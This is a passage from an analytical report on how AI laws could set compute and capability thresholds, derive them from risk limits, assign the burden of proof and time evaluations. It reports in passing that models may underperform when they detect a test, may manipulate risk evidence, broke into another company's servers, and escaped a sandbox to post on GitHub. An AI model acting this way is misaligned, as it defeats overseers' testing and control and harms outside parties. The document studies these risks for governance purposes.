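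They conclude that because compute is a weak proxy, lawmakers should attach lighter and more provisional duties to it than to a more precise metric. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and perhaps take some precautions. Capability tests should then determine the lasting safeguards, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be free to drop the precautions. This answers part of the criticism from the researcher Sara Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes as calling hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted". Her objection that compute tracks risk poorly applies most strongly to laws that base final decisions on compute, though a threshold used only as a first filter still fails if dangerous models fall below it.

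### How capable models slip below the line

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP today to give a novice serious help with a pathogen. Two years later, a developer could reach the same ability with about 10²⁴ FLOP at the slowest rate and less than 10²² at the fastest.

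Repeatedly lowering the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress would bring in more and more small developers. Heim and Koessler therefore see such progress as an argument for moving the threshold in either direction. They would also raise it if testing showed that the models just above it were harmless, or if society became better at defending itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

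Developers can avoid a compute threshold more directly through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the small model keeps much of the large one's performance. This weakens the claim that compute thresholds are hard to avoid, at least for anyone with access to a better model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other techniques, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of old models and expanding a model after its first training.

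Compute thresholds also leave out compute used after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so a developer can improve their results by letting them run longer. *Beyond Training* compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. This would be awkward for a scope threshold, since a developer cannot know before training how long users will let the model run, and the total would vary by task.

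Some capable models already appear to fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025, but neither is on Epoch AI's list of models estimated to have reached the EU's threshold. The threshold can also miss specialised biological tools, which typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, who doubt that a compute threshold suits them at all. It can also be too broad. Epoch AI's list includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2, which are unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen.

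### How many models exceed each line

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and 22 more that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. The number has grown since. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI paper, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. With its 2026 staffing, the Commission would then have three to nine models per evaluator.

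The higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, covers far fewer models. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. These projections leave out models that companies never disclose. They also count a base model and its later variants as one, so a law that treated each variant separately would cover more models.

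### What makes a threshold good

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at the request of California's governor, start from the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, they can use revenue or headcount. If they are worried about misuse, results from tests of dangerous capabilities fit better, and if they fear disruption from a product that everyone depends on, they can count users. Three practical criteria then limit the choice:

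- Determination time: a developer can't change how it handled its training data if it learns only after release that the law covers it.
- Measurability: people must agree on how to take the measurement, or implementation will stall.
- External verifiability: someone other than the company should be able to check the result. An earlier New York law on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few complied.

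They add that officials must be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its number, because a metric can go out of date.

Heim and Koessler rate compute as easier to verify than capability. Bommasani and colleagues partly disagree, because outsiders may be able to repeat a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's hardware. Epoch AI's experience suggests that the public does struggle to check compute, since it could make high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models it covered. A regulator with the legal power to question cloud providers is in a much better position to do so.

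### The alternatives compared

| Scope threshold | Ease of measurement | Earliest answer | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy for the developer | Before training | Distil a larger model, or rely more on inference |
| Company revenue | Easy, from accounts | Before training | Move the work to a separate company |
| Spending on training | Fairly easy, but companies allocate costs differently | Before training | Shift costs to a partner or another budget |
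| Benchmark scores | Hard to do well | After training | Choose favourable tests, or make the model underperform |
| Distance from the frontier | Hard, and needs an up-to-date ranking | After training | The same as for benchmarks |
| Number of users | Easy for a hosted service, hard for downloadable models | Usually after release | Keep the model internal |
| Designation by a regulator | Depends on the regulator's staff and evidence | Whenever the regulator has enough information | Withhold information, or lobby |

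A revenue threshold is entity-based, so it covers a company instead of a particular model. One large advantage over a compute threshold is that a big developer's distilled, experimental and purely internal models all stay in scope. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against generic company measures. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model, and a test based on size alone would also cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. Counting only AI revenue or AI spending would exclude those firms but could still miss small developers of influential models.

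A fixed spending threshold also lets through more capable models every year, and does so faster than a compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million of training cost. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates above, the effective compute available just below a fixed FLOP threshold grows ninefold in two years, compared with about 17-fold just below a fixed dollar threshold.

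Effective compute adjusts computing power for better algorithms, but researchers have not agreed on which performance test to measure it against, and an outsider may need a company's secrets to check the figure. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use it internally and that regulators not use it for now.

A relative capability threshold moves with the technology, so nobody has to update a number. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best ones on a wide range of capability benchmarks. But this makes scope depend on other companies. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be close to today's, so very few systems would qualify until rivals caught up, whereas many would qualify if progress sped up. A rival's release could also take a model out of scope even though the model remained just as useful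 to someone making a weapon. Brundage and colleagues accept that cruder proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps to explain why regulators prefer them.

Regulators could make the compute threshold relative too, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been a tenth of Grok-3's compute, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gave compute figures for 25 models above the EU's threshold, and only six of them would still have been covered. By training one very large model, a company would have exempted most of its competitors from the law.

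User numbers are useful for estimating how many people a faulty product could harm, but they are of little use for estimating the harm one malicious user could do. They are of no use for assessing the risk from a model stolen before its release.

Designation lets officials name a model that no formula covers, so it is the most flexible option and the least predictable for companies. It also requires officials to have enough staff and to make the work a priority. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate models using several criteria, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission put off further work on those criteria in its plans for 2026.

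### Combining a crude filter with better tests

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. This is much the same approach as Heim and Koessler's, in which lawmakers use a crude filter to decide which developers must test their models, then base those developers' obligations on the results.

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested, while the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some unnecessary testing. This favours a fairly low threshold, provided that the first duties are light and developers can quickly be exempted from the rest. Bertuzzi reports that Yoshua Bengio and other experts have supported both revising the EU's threshold and letting companies rebut the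 presumption that a model above it is risky. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant rapid exemptions, though they expect some errors with any method.

Who a law covers depends on how it combines its thresholds as well as where it sets them. If a developer must exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, a small laboratory with a very capable model is exempt. If exceeding either is enough, the law covers that laboratory once it trains on a large enough scale, and also covers a rich company's distilled models, however little compute they used. Neither version covers a small laboratory that distils someone else's model, so a regulator would need the power to designate such laboratories. Designation would only require the laboratory to test its model for, say, help with biological weapons. The results would determine whether it also had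 to add safeguards.

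## How can a dangerous capability be defined precisely enough to trigger a duty?

Once a law specifies which models developers must test, it must also specify which results oblige them to act. A model's score on a biology test means little until someone has connected it to a harm. Koessler and colleagues propose starting with a limit on risk and using a risk model to derive a capability threshold from it. Working through this method with numbers makes it easier to judge, because doing so shows how much a regulator has to assume.

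### From a harm to a test result

If the harm is a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people, the regulator must decide over what period and area to count such attacks, and how closely the model must be connected to them. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit companies' annual planning but could miss weapons that take years to develop. The area may need to be the whole world, because developers offer their services globally. A law could also count only direct effects, such as an attacker's use of the model, and exclude indirect ones, such as job losses.

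The regulator then sets a limit. Suppose it tolerates an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that an attack succeeds because of the model, and expects five attempts a year. With probabilities this small, the added risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in each attempt's chance of success:

largest tolerable increase per attempt = 1/10,000 ÷ 5 = 1/50,000

This assumes that the model has no effect on how many people try. Suppose instead that an unaided attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and that five more people a year make one because of the model. The extra attempts alone would use up half the limit. The model could then raise the chance of success by only 1 in 200,000 for each of the ten attempts.

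No test can measure an increase of 1 in 50,000. Even if testers could safely stage realistic attempts, they would have to see about 150,000 of them fail, with no successes, to be 95% confident that the success rate was below that figure. The regulator therefore needs to use an ability that testers can measure as a proxy for the risk.

One way to find the capability that would reach the limit is to break the attack into stages. Koessler and colleagues mention five: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release. Suppose a novice without AI has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each stage, and so a 1 in 100,000 chance overall. Reaching the limit, an added 1 in 50,000, would mean tripling the overall chance. A model could do this by raising the chance of success from 10% to 30% at one stage, or from 10% to about 12.5% at all five.

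By the usual statistical conventions, an uplift trial needs about 60 novices using the model and 60 working without it to detect a rise in success rate from 10% to 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% takes about 2,500 in each group. A capability threshold therefore works best where one difficult step holds attackers back, and it can miss a model that helps a little with every step.

In this example, the capability threshold would be the ability to raise novices' success at any one stage to 30%. Trials with people are slow, so a developer might screen its models with written questions or automated tasks. This screening would be reliable only if earlier trials had shown which score corresponds to a 30% success rate.

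The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the regulator expected fifty attempts a year instead of five, a model would reach the limit by raising success at one stage from 10% to just 12%. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They would let a company keep a threshold that looks too lax if it has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brings large benefits. That discretion is sensible in a company's own planning, but it would create a loophole in a law unless the regulator also had to agree.

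### Where a tolerable risk could come from

Regulators in other industries have set their risk limits in three ways. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, a few weighed costs against benefits, and most appear to have copied another industry or country. Koessler and colleagues report that many now limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

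Copying limits from other industries works less well for disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, those limits range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. With five attempts a year, the tolerable increase per attempt would then lie between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 billion. A legislature would have to choose a figure within that range itself.

How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic releases and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the sum of the old limits. An AI law would also need to state whether its limit applies to a model, a developer or the whole industry. If five developers each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total is 1 in 2,000.

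Koessler and colleagues take seriously several objections to risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers, so neither can estimate the risk well alone. A company can also choose assumptions that produce a low estimate, then present it with false precision. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each stage of an attack, so that no one person can control the overall estimate.

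They reply that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, but don't say so. A figure set in advance makes it harder to rationalise a decision afterwards. It also lets a regulator compare harms and notice if a company tolerates far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens.

The companies have mostly avoided such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores involve judgement, and they measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a regulator enforcing a framework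 can rely only on the written commitment.

For now, a risk estimate is more useful for checking a capability threshold than as a legal test. If every plausible set of assumptions puts the risk at a company's threshold a thousand times above the limit, the regulator has good reason to reject the threshold. But it could not fairly penalise a company because one estimate is 50% above the limit, since other plausible assumptions might put the risk below it.

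### What the companies wrote

The table paraphrases the thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
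|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, a potentially catastrophic weapon. A second threshold covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process through connected equipment. |
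| Cyberattack | No threshold in its current table | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Critical includes progress at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months |

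Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause that harm. In the version of its framework that METR surveyed in December 2025, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind also has thresholds for cyberattack and machine learning research. Because the weapons threshold refers to expected harm, it is close to a risk threshold, and no test result can show that it has been reached without a risk model.

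Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" leaves open how many novices the model must help, with which steps, and by how much. OpenAI's threshold for novices doesn't specify a number either, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In a country where a million people have basic training in biology, that would be anywhere from 100 to a million possible attackers.

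A regulator could still check parts of each definition, and could require companies to supply what is missing.

| Wording | What is unclear | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Significantly help" (Anthropic) | How much help, and for how many people | Success rates of novices with and without the model |
| "Severe scale" (Google DeepMind) | How many deaths or how much damage | The scenarios and the harm estimated for each |
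| "Reasonably hardened targets" (OpenAI, High) | How good the defences must be | Success against a named set of fully updated systems |
| "Many" critical systems (OpenAI, Critical) | How many | The number of unknown flaws that the model exploited without help |
| "Double the rate of progress" (Anthropic) | Which measure of progress | The trend data and the baseline |

Anthropic defines its threshold for new biological weapons more precisely, without requiring a numerical risk estimate. The model must let a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred specialists. The weapon must also be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A regulator could recruit a comparable team for a trial and argue about the result in definite terms.

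Automated research is the hardest capability to define precisely, because the ability lies in the pace of a whole company's work. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, as computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold. At OpenAI's factor of five, it would grow about 59,000-fold in a year, assuming the same baseline.

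The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's threshold takes effect. The arithmetic is plausible, since seven months at five times the normal pace is almost three years' worth of progress. The critique also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of models or said how many months count as "several".

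Anthropic has had to clarify its own definition twice. The February 2026 wording could have referred either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant faster progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A legislature that had copied the February text into a statute would have needed two amendments in under five months to make the same clarifications.

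### Help compared with what?

A capability threshold can describe a model's absolute ability or how much it adds to what people could already do. Tests of absolute ability are simpler, because they need no comparison group and other testers can repeat them. They suit harms that a model could cause largely on its own, such as the unaided attacks in OpenAI's Critical threshold. They are less useful for biological advice, where a model may answer difficult questions correctly without giving a novice any information beyond what is in a textbook.

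Measuring uplift solves this problem but requires a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. According to METR, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which could exclude any help that a rival's model also provides.

A baseline that moves with the technology lets risk build up in small steps. Suppose a duty applies when a model triples novices' chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 20% over the last one. If each model is compared with its predecessor, none triggers the duty, even though seven increases of 20% multiply the original chance by about 3.6. A fixed baseline would trigger the duty at the seventh model.

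Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. Testers must keep the comparison group away from tools that everyone now uses, which gets harder every year. A developer may also have to restrict a model that adds nothing to what an attacker can download elsewhere, which burdens users without protecting anyone. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company takes its competitors' future models into account, all of them can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

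Anthropic reports both a model's absolute risk and how much the model adds to the risk from other companies' systems. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if the added risk is small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. A law could separate the two measures more firmly. It could use a baseline with a fixed date to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, and consider the availability of similar models only when setting what the developer must do next.

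Whatever the baseline, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, suggests a different comparison, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would also require an agreed measure of human ability, which doesn't exist for most of the abilities that matter.

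### One line or several

Lawmakers who set a single threshold must choose between a low one that burdens developers of fairly harmless models and a high one that may take effect too late. OpenAI avoids this choice by attaching different duties to its two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards against misuse and other severe harms during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

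Other industries often use two limits on risk. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit may not go ahead. Between the two limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower limit, they need do nothing further. Critics say the middle duty is vague and can stifle innovation. For AI, it would at least let a regulator demand that a developer reduce the risk from a model that was getting close to the upper limit.

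Each extra tier adds work because it needs its own definition and tests. Microsoft has four levels for weapons, and its description of the third contains two alternatives, one for experts and one for people with moderate skill. Anthropic used to promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it. It dropped the promise in 2025 because, in its experience, capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

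Lawmakers can limit the number of tiers by deciding on the duties first. If two tiers would impose the same duties, lawmakers can drop one. Two tiers will often be enough, one requiring safeguards before release and a higher one restricting development itself.

### A number or a description

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, though METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. A score offers the certainty of a rule but is as easy to game, and it can stop measuring the capability once models have been trained on the test questions. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or turn out too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

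*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development when a model's "time horizon", as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body making the assessment. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The proposal has advantages because the measurement comes from outside the company and is the same for every developer.

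It also has weaknesses that should concern a legislature. To measure a two-month horizon properly, testers need many tasks that take people about two months, and those tasks are slow and expensive to create. A model could also pass many long programming tasks but still be poor at choosing research directions. A duty triggered by this figure might therefore stop harmless work, or apply too late to a company whose AI is unusually good at research.

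People can agree on a numerical threshold and still dispute whether it has been crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, just below Anthropic's threshold of two. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The data are so uncertain that a regulator can learn almost nothing from the difference between 1.97 and 2.

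Lawmakers could describe the dangerous capability in the statute and have each developer publish the test results that it treats as reaching that threshold. The developer would have to explain why those results indicate the capability, and could change the threshold only by giving its reasons before the next test. It could then replace an outdated test, but would be less able to change the threshold after seeing a score it disliked.

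### How large a margin

An alert threshold has to allow for how much a model might improve before the next test and how far the test might understate its ability. Suppose a score of 70% on a set of laboratory tasks indicates the dangerous ability. If models gain up to 10 points between tests, and a test can understate ability by up to 5 points, the alert threshold should be no higher than 55%. If testing were less frequent, the threshold would have to be lower.

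In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to set its margin in advance, as a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the model under test and the capability threshold. A year later, the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It replaced the fixed buffer with a duty to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the evaluation results.

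A warning can also lead to more testing instead of stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, the company must evaluate the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. A false alarm then wastes relatively little effort, so the company can set the checkpoint low. Anthropic's current policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may make sense for automated research too.

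Forecasts offer another way to act early. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers acceleration that the company has observed or expects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner explains that expectations matter because the research that caused faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it withheld some of the forecasts from the public. A law that relies on forecasts would have to give the regulator access to them.

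### Who must prove what

Test results are often unclear, so the law has to specify what happens when they are. If a duty applies only when a model "has reached" a threshold, a developer with unclear results can carry on as before. The law could instead apply the duty unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold, in which case a developer with unclear results would have to comply.

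In the earlier example, the threshold was a 30% success rate at one stage. Suppose that 12 of 60 novices who use the model succeed. The observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. A law that required proof of danger would impose no duty, because the best estimate is below the threshold, but a law that required proof of safety would impose one, because the true rate could still be 30%. If the developer ran a larger trial and 48 of 240 novices succeeded, the plausible range would narrow to about 15% to 26%, and the duty would no longer apply under the second law. Putting the burden of proof on developers therefore gives them a reason to test more thoroughly.

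This range accounts only for chance, not for poor elicitation or a model that underperforms because it detects the test. A developer that has to prove safety should therefore also have to show how hard its testers tried to elicit the capability.

No amount of testing can rule out a capability, so the law must also specify how much doubt is tolerable. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the duty should apply once the chance that the model has reached the threshold exceeds about 1%. The ratio should be higher for a threshold that concerns mass death, and lower where the duty is drastic, such as a long halt to development.

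Companies have sometimes accepted the burden themselves. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI tightened security while testing continued. Several weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Since 2024, Anthropic has required an affirmative case that its models are far enough from its thresholds. When it found in early 2026 that ruling out automated research required more subjective judgement than it liked, it published a report on its model's sabotage risk anyway. When a duty only requires a company to write a report, complying can be easier than proving that the duty does not apply.

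Anthropic's current wording on automated research is less cautious. The company considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, so a finding of uncertainty has no automatic effect. Some external checks depend on the same decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a model that the company judges to have crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's arrangement has a similar weakness, because self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had assessed.

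Independent judgement becomes more important as models get better at research. Anthropic warns that AI systems could eventually do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessment, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore calls for very high standards of proof at that stage. It also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

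## When should evaluations be required?

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests a model against it, so a law must also specify when developers have to test. The timing determines which models the law covers and how far a model can exceed a threshold before anyone notices. A requirement to test just before release would apply before outsiders get access, but it would not cover models that are never released. Those models can also cause harm. In July 2026, during an evaluation, agents running mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into another company's servers.

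### From the first forecast to the last re-test

Before training a model, a developer can test weaker ones. Shevlane and colleagues suggest evaluating both earlier models and the small experimental ones that lead up to a large training run, then forecasting how the planned model will score. Plans are easiest to change at this stage, when the developer can still choose a smaller model or improve its security before there are any weights to steal. But a forecast will miss abilities that appear suddenly, and developers can't use it to predict the effects of a training method that nobody has tried.

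During training, developers can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. These tests catch abilities that grow faster than forecast while the developer can still pause or adjust the run. But they can understate what the finished model will do, because a half-trained model often follows instructions poorly and lacks skills that later stages add. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply during the stage of training where models now gain many of their skills as agents.

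Testing before internal deployment happens just before staff and automated systems start using the model in the company's own work. It matters most for dangers that need no outside user, such as sabotage, theft of the weights or runaway automated research. It misses problems that only appear in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after some staff were given access to a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in one incident a pre-release model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and posted to GitHub. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Gradual access would be a sensible addition to any test at this stage.

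Testing a model just before public release lets the developer test the finished product together with its safeguards, and lets a regulator easily check whether the test came before the release. But this is also when a company is keenest to launch. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulation could set a minimum duration for these tests, including the time outside researchers have with the model.

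After release, a developer may fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or publish its weights. A duty to re-test after a "material change" covers such cases, but someone must decide which changes are material. Many small updates can also add up to a large one. A law could address this by requiring each new version to be compared with the last fully evaluated version instead of the one just before it.

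Re-testing at fixed intervals catches gradual changes that no single decision causes, such as users finding better ways to prompt an old model. Nobody has to judge whether a change is large enough to require a new test. But if progress is fast, a model can improve a lot between tests.

Unexpected events can also call for a new test. An incident may show that an earlier evaluation missed something, and a new elicitation method can make results out of date for every model tested without it. Re-testing in these cases necessarily comes late, and it happens only if someone recognises and reports the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all incidents of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones. Investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training produced it,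 which repeating the original test might not reveal.

### Calendar, compute or event

A law can base the timing of evaluations on the calendar, growth in effective compute, or events such as a release. The first company policies relied heavily on effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, set the shortest interval and called for evaluations at every twofold increase. All three leading developers have since stopped using a fixed multiple of effective compute as their main trigger.

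| Company | Early schedule | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to allow for better fine-tuning and elicitation (2023) | Risk reports every three to six months (from February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Every twofold rise in effective compute (2023) | New deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold, including major agents used only inside the company (2025) |
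| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (2024) | Regular testing, without a fixed multiple (2025) |

One reason for the change, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, is that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore wanted evaluations that it could run more frequently. A trigger based mostly on the size of training runs could miss such improvements. OpenAI's later documents spread assessments and safeguards over more of a model's life. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that risk assessment may take place throughout that time, but does not commit to dates. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, assigns different safeguards to research, internal deployment and external deployment, and places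 alignment tests at the internal deployment stage.

A calendar deadline is the easiest trigger to enforce, because a regulator needs only a date to see that a report is late. Calendar deadlines suit published reports especially well. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access like an employee's and having them assess a developer continuously, with detailed reports at least quarterly. But calendar deadlines don't account for how much the models have changed, so a quarter with no new model requires the same report as a quarter with three.

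A compute trigger follows progress, but an outsider may need the company's secrets to check it. OpenAI pointed to perplexity as another possible measure in November 2026, when it proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A developer can measure it automatically on any checkpoint, and it reflects gains from both algorithms and computing power. However, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a duty based only on perplexity could miss the kind of training that came before the July attack.

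Event triggers place the test just before the risk changes, and they give a developer a reason to finish it, since the release has to wait. But the developer controls many of the events, and can call a launch a "preview" or a new model an "update" to avoid a test. A law can limit this by defining the event in terms of access, for example as the first time anyone outside the evaluation team can use the model.

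These triggers work better together. A law could require a test before each major expansion of access. It could also require one when, since the last test, effective compute has risen by a set multiple or a set number of months has passed, whichever comes first.

### How far a model can move between tests

The time between tests under a compute trigger depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to rise by a factor of *m* is:

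months = 12 × log *m* ÷ log *g*

With twelvefold annual growth, a fourfold rise takes 6.7 months and a twofold rise takes 3.3. Twelvefold is only an illustration, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses ninefold in its example of normal growth, which makes the intervals slightly longer. But METR estimated from Anthropic's August figures that progress was running at 1.97 times its earlier pace, which would turn ninefold annual growth into about 76-fold. That estimate is very uncertain, so ninefold and 76-fold are better read as a plausible range for late 2026 than as a forecast.

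| Annual growth in effective compute | Time for a twofold rise | Time for a fourfold rise | Time for a sixfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 12-fold | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 76-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 5.0 months |

The interval between tests in turn determines how low the alert threshold must be. In the earlier example, a score of 70% on a set of laboratory tasks indicated a dangerous ability, and a test could understate ability by five points. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute adds another five points. A model tested at every fourfold rise can then gain 10 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 55%. Testing at every twofold rise would allow 60%, and testing at every sixfold rise about 52%. These figures stay the same however fast the company increases effective compute,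 because those increases trigger the tests.

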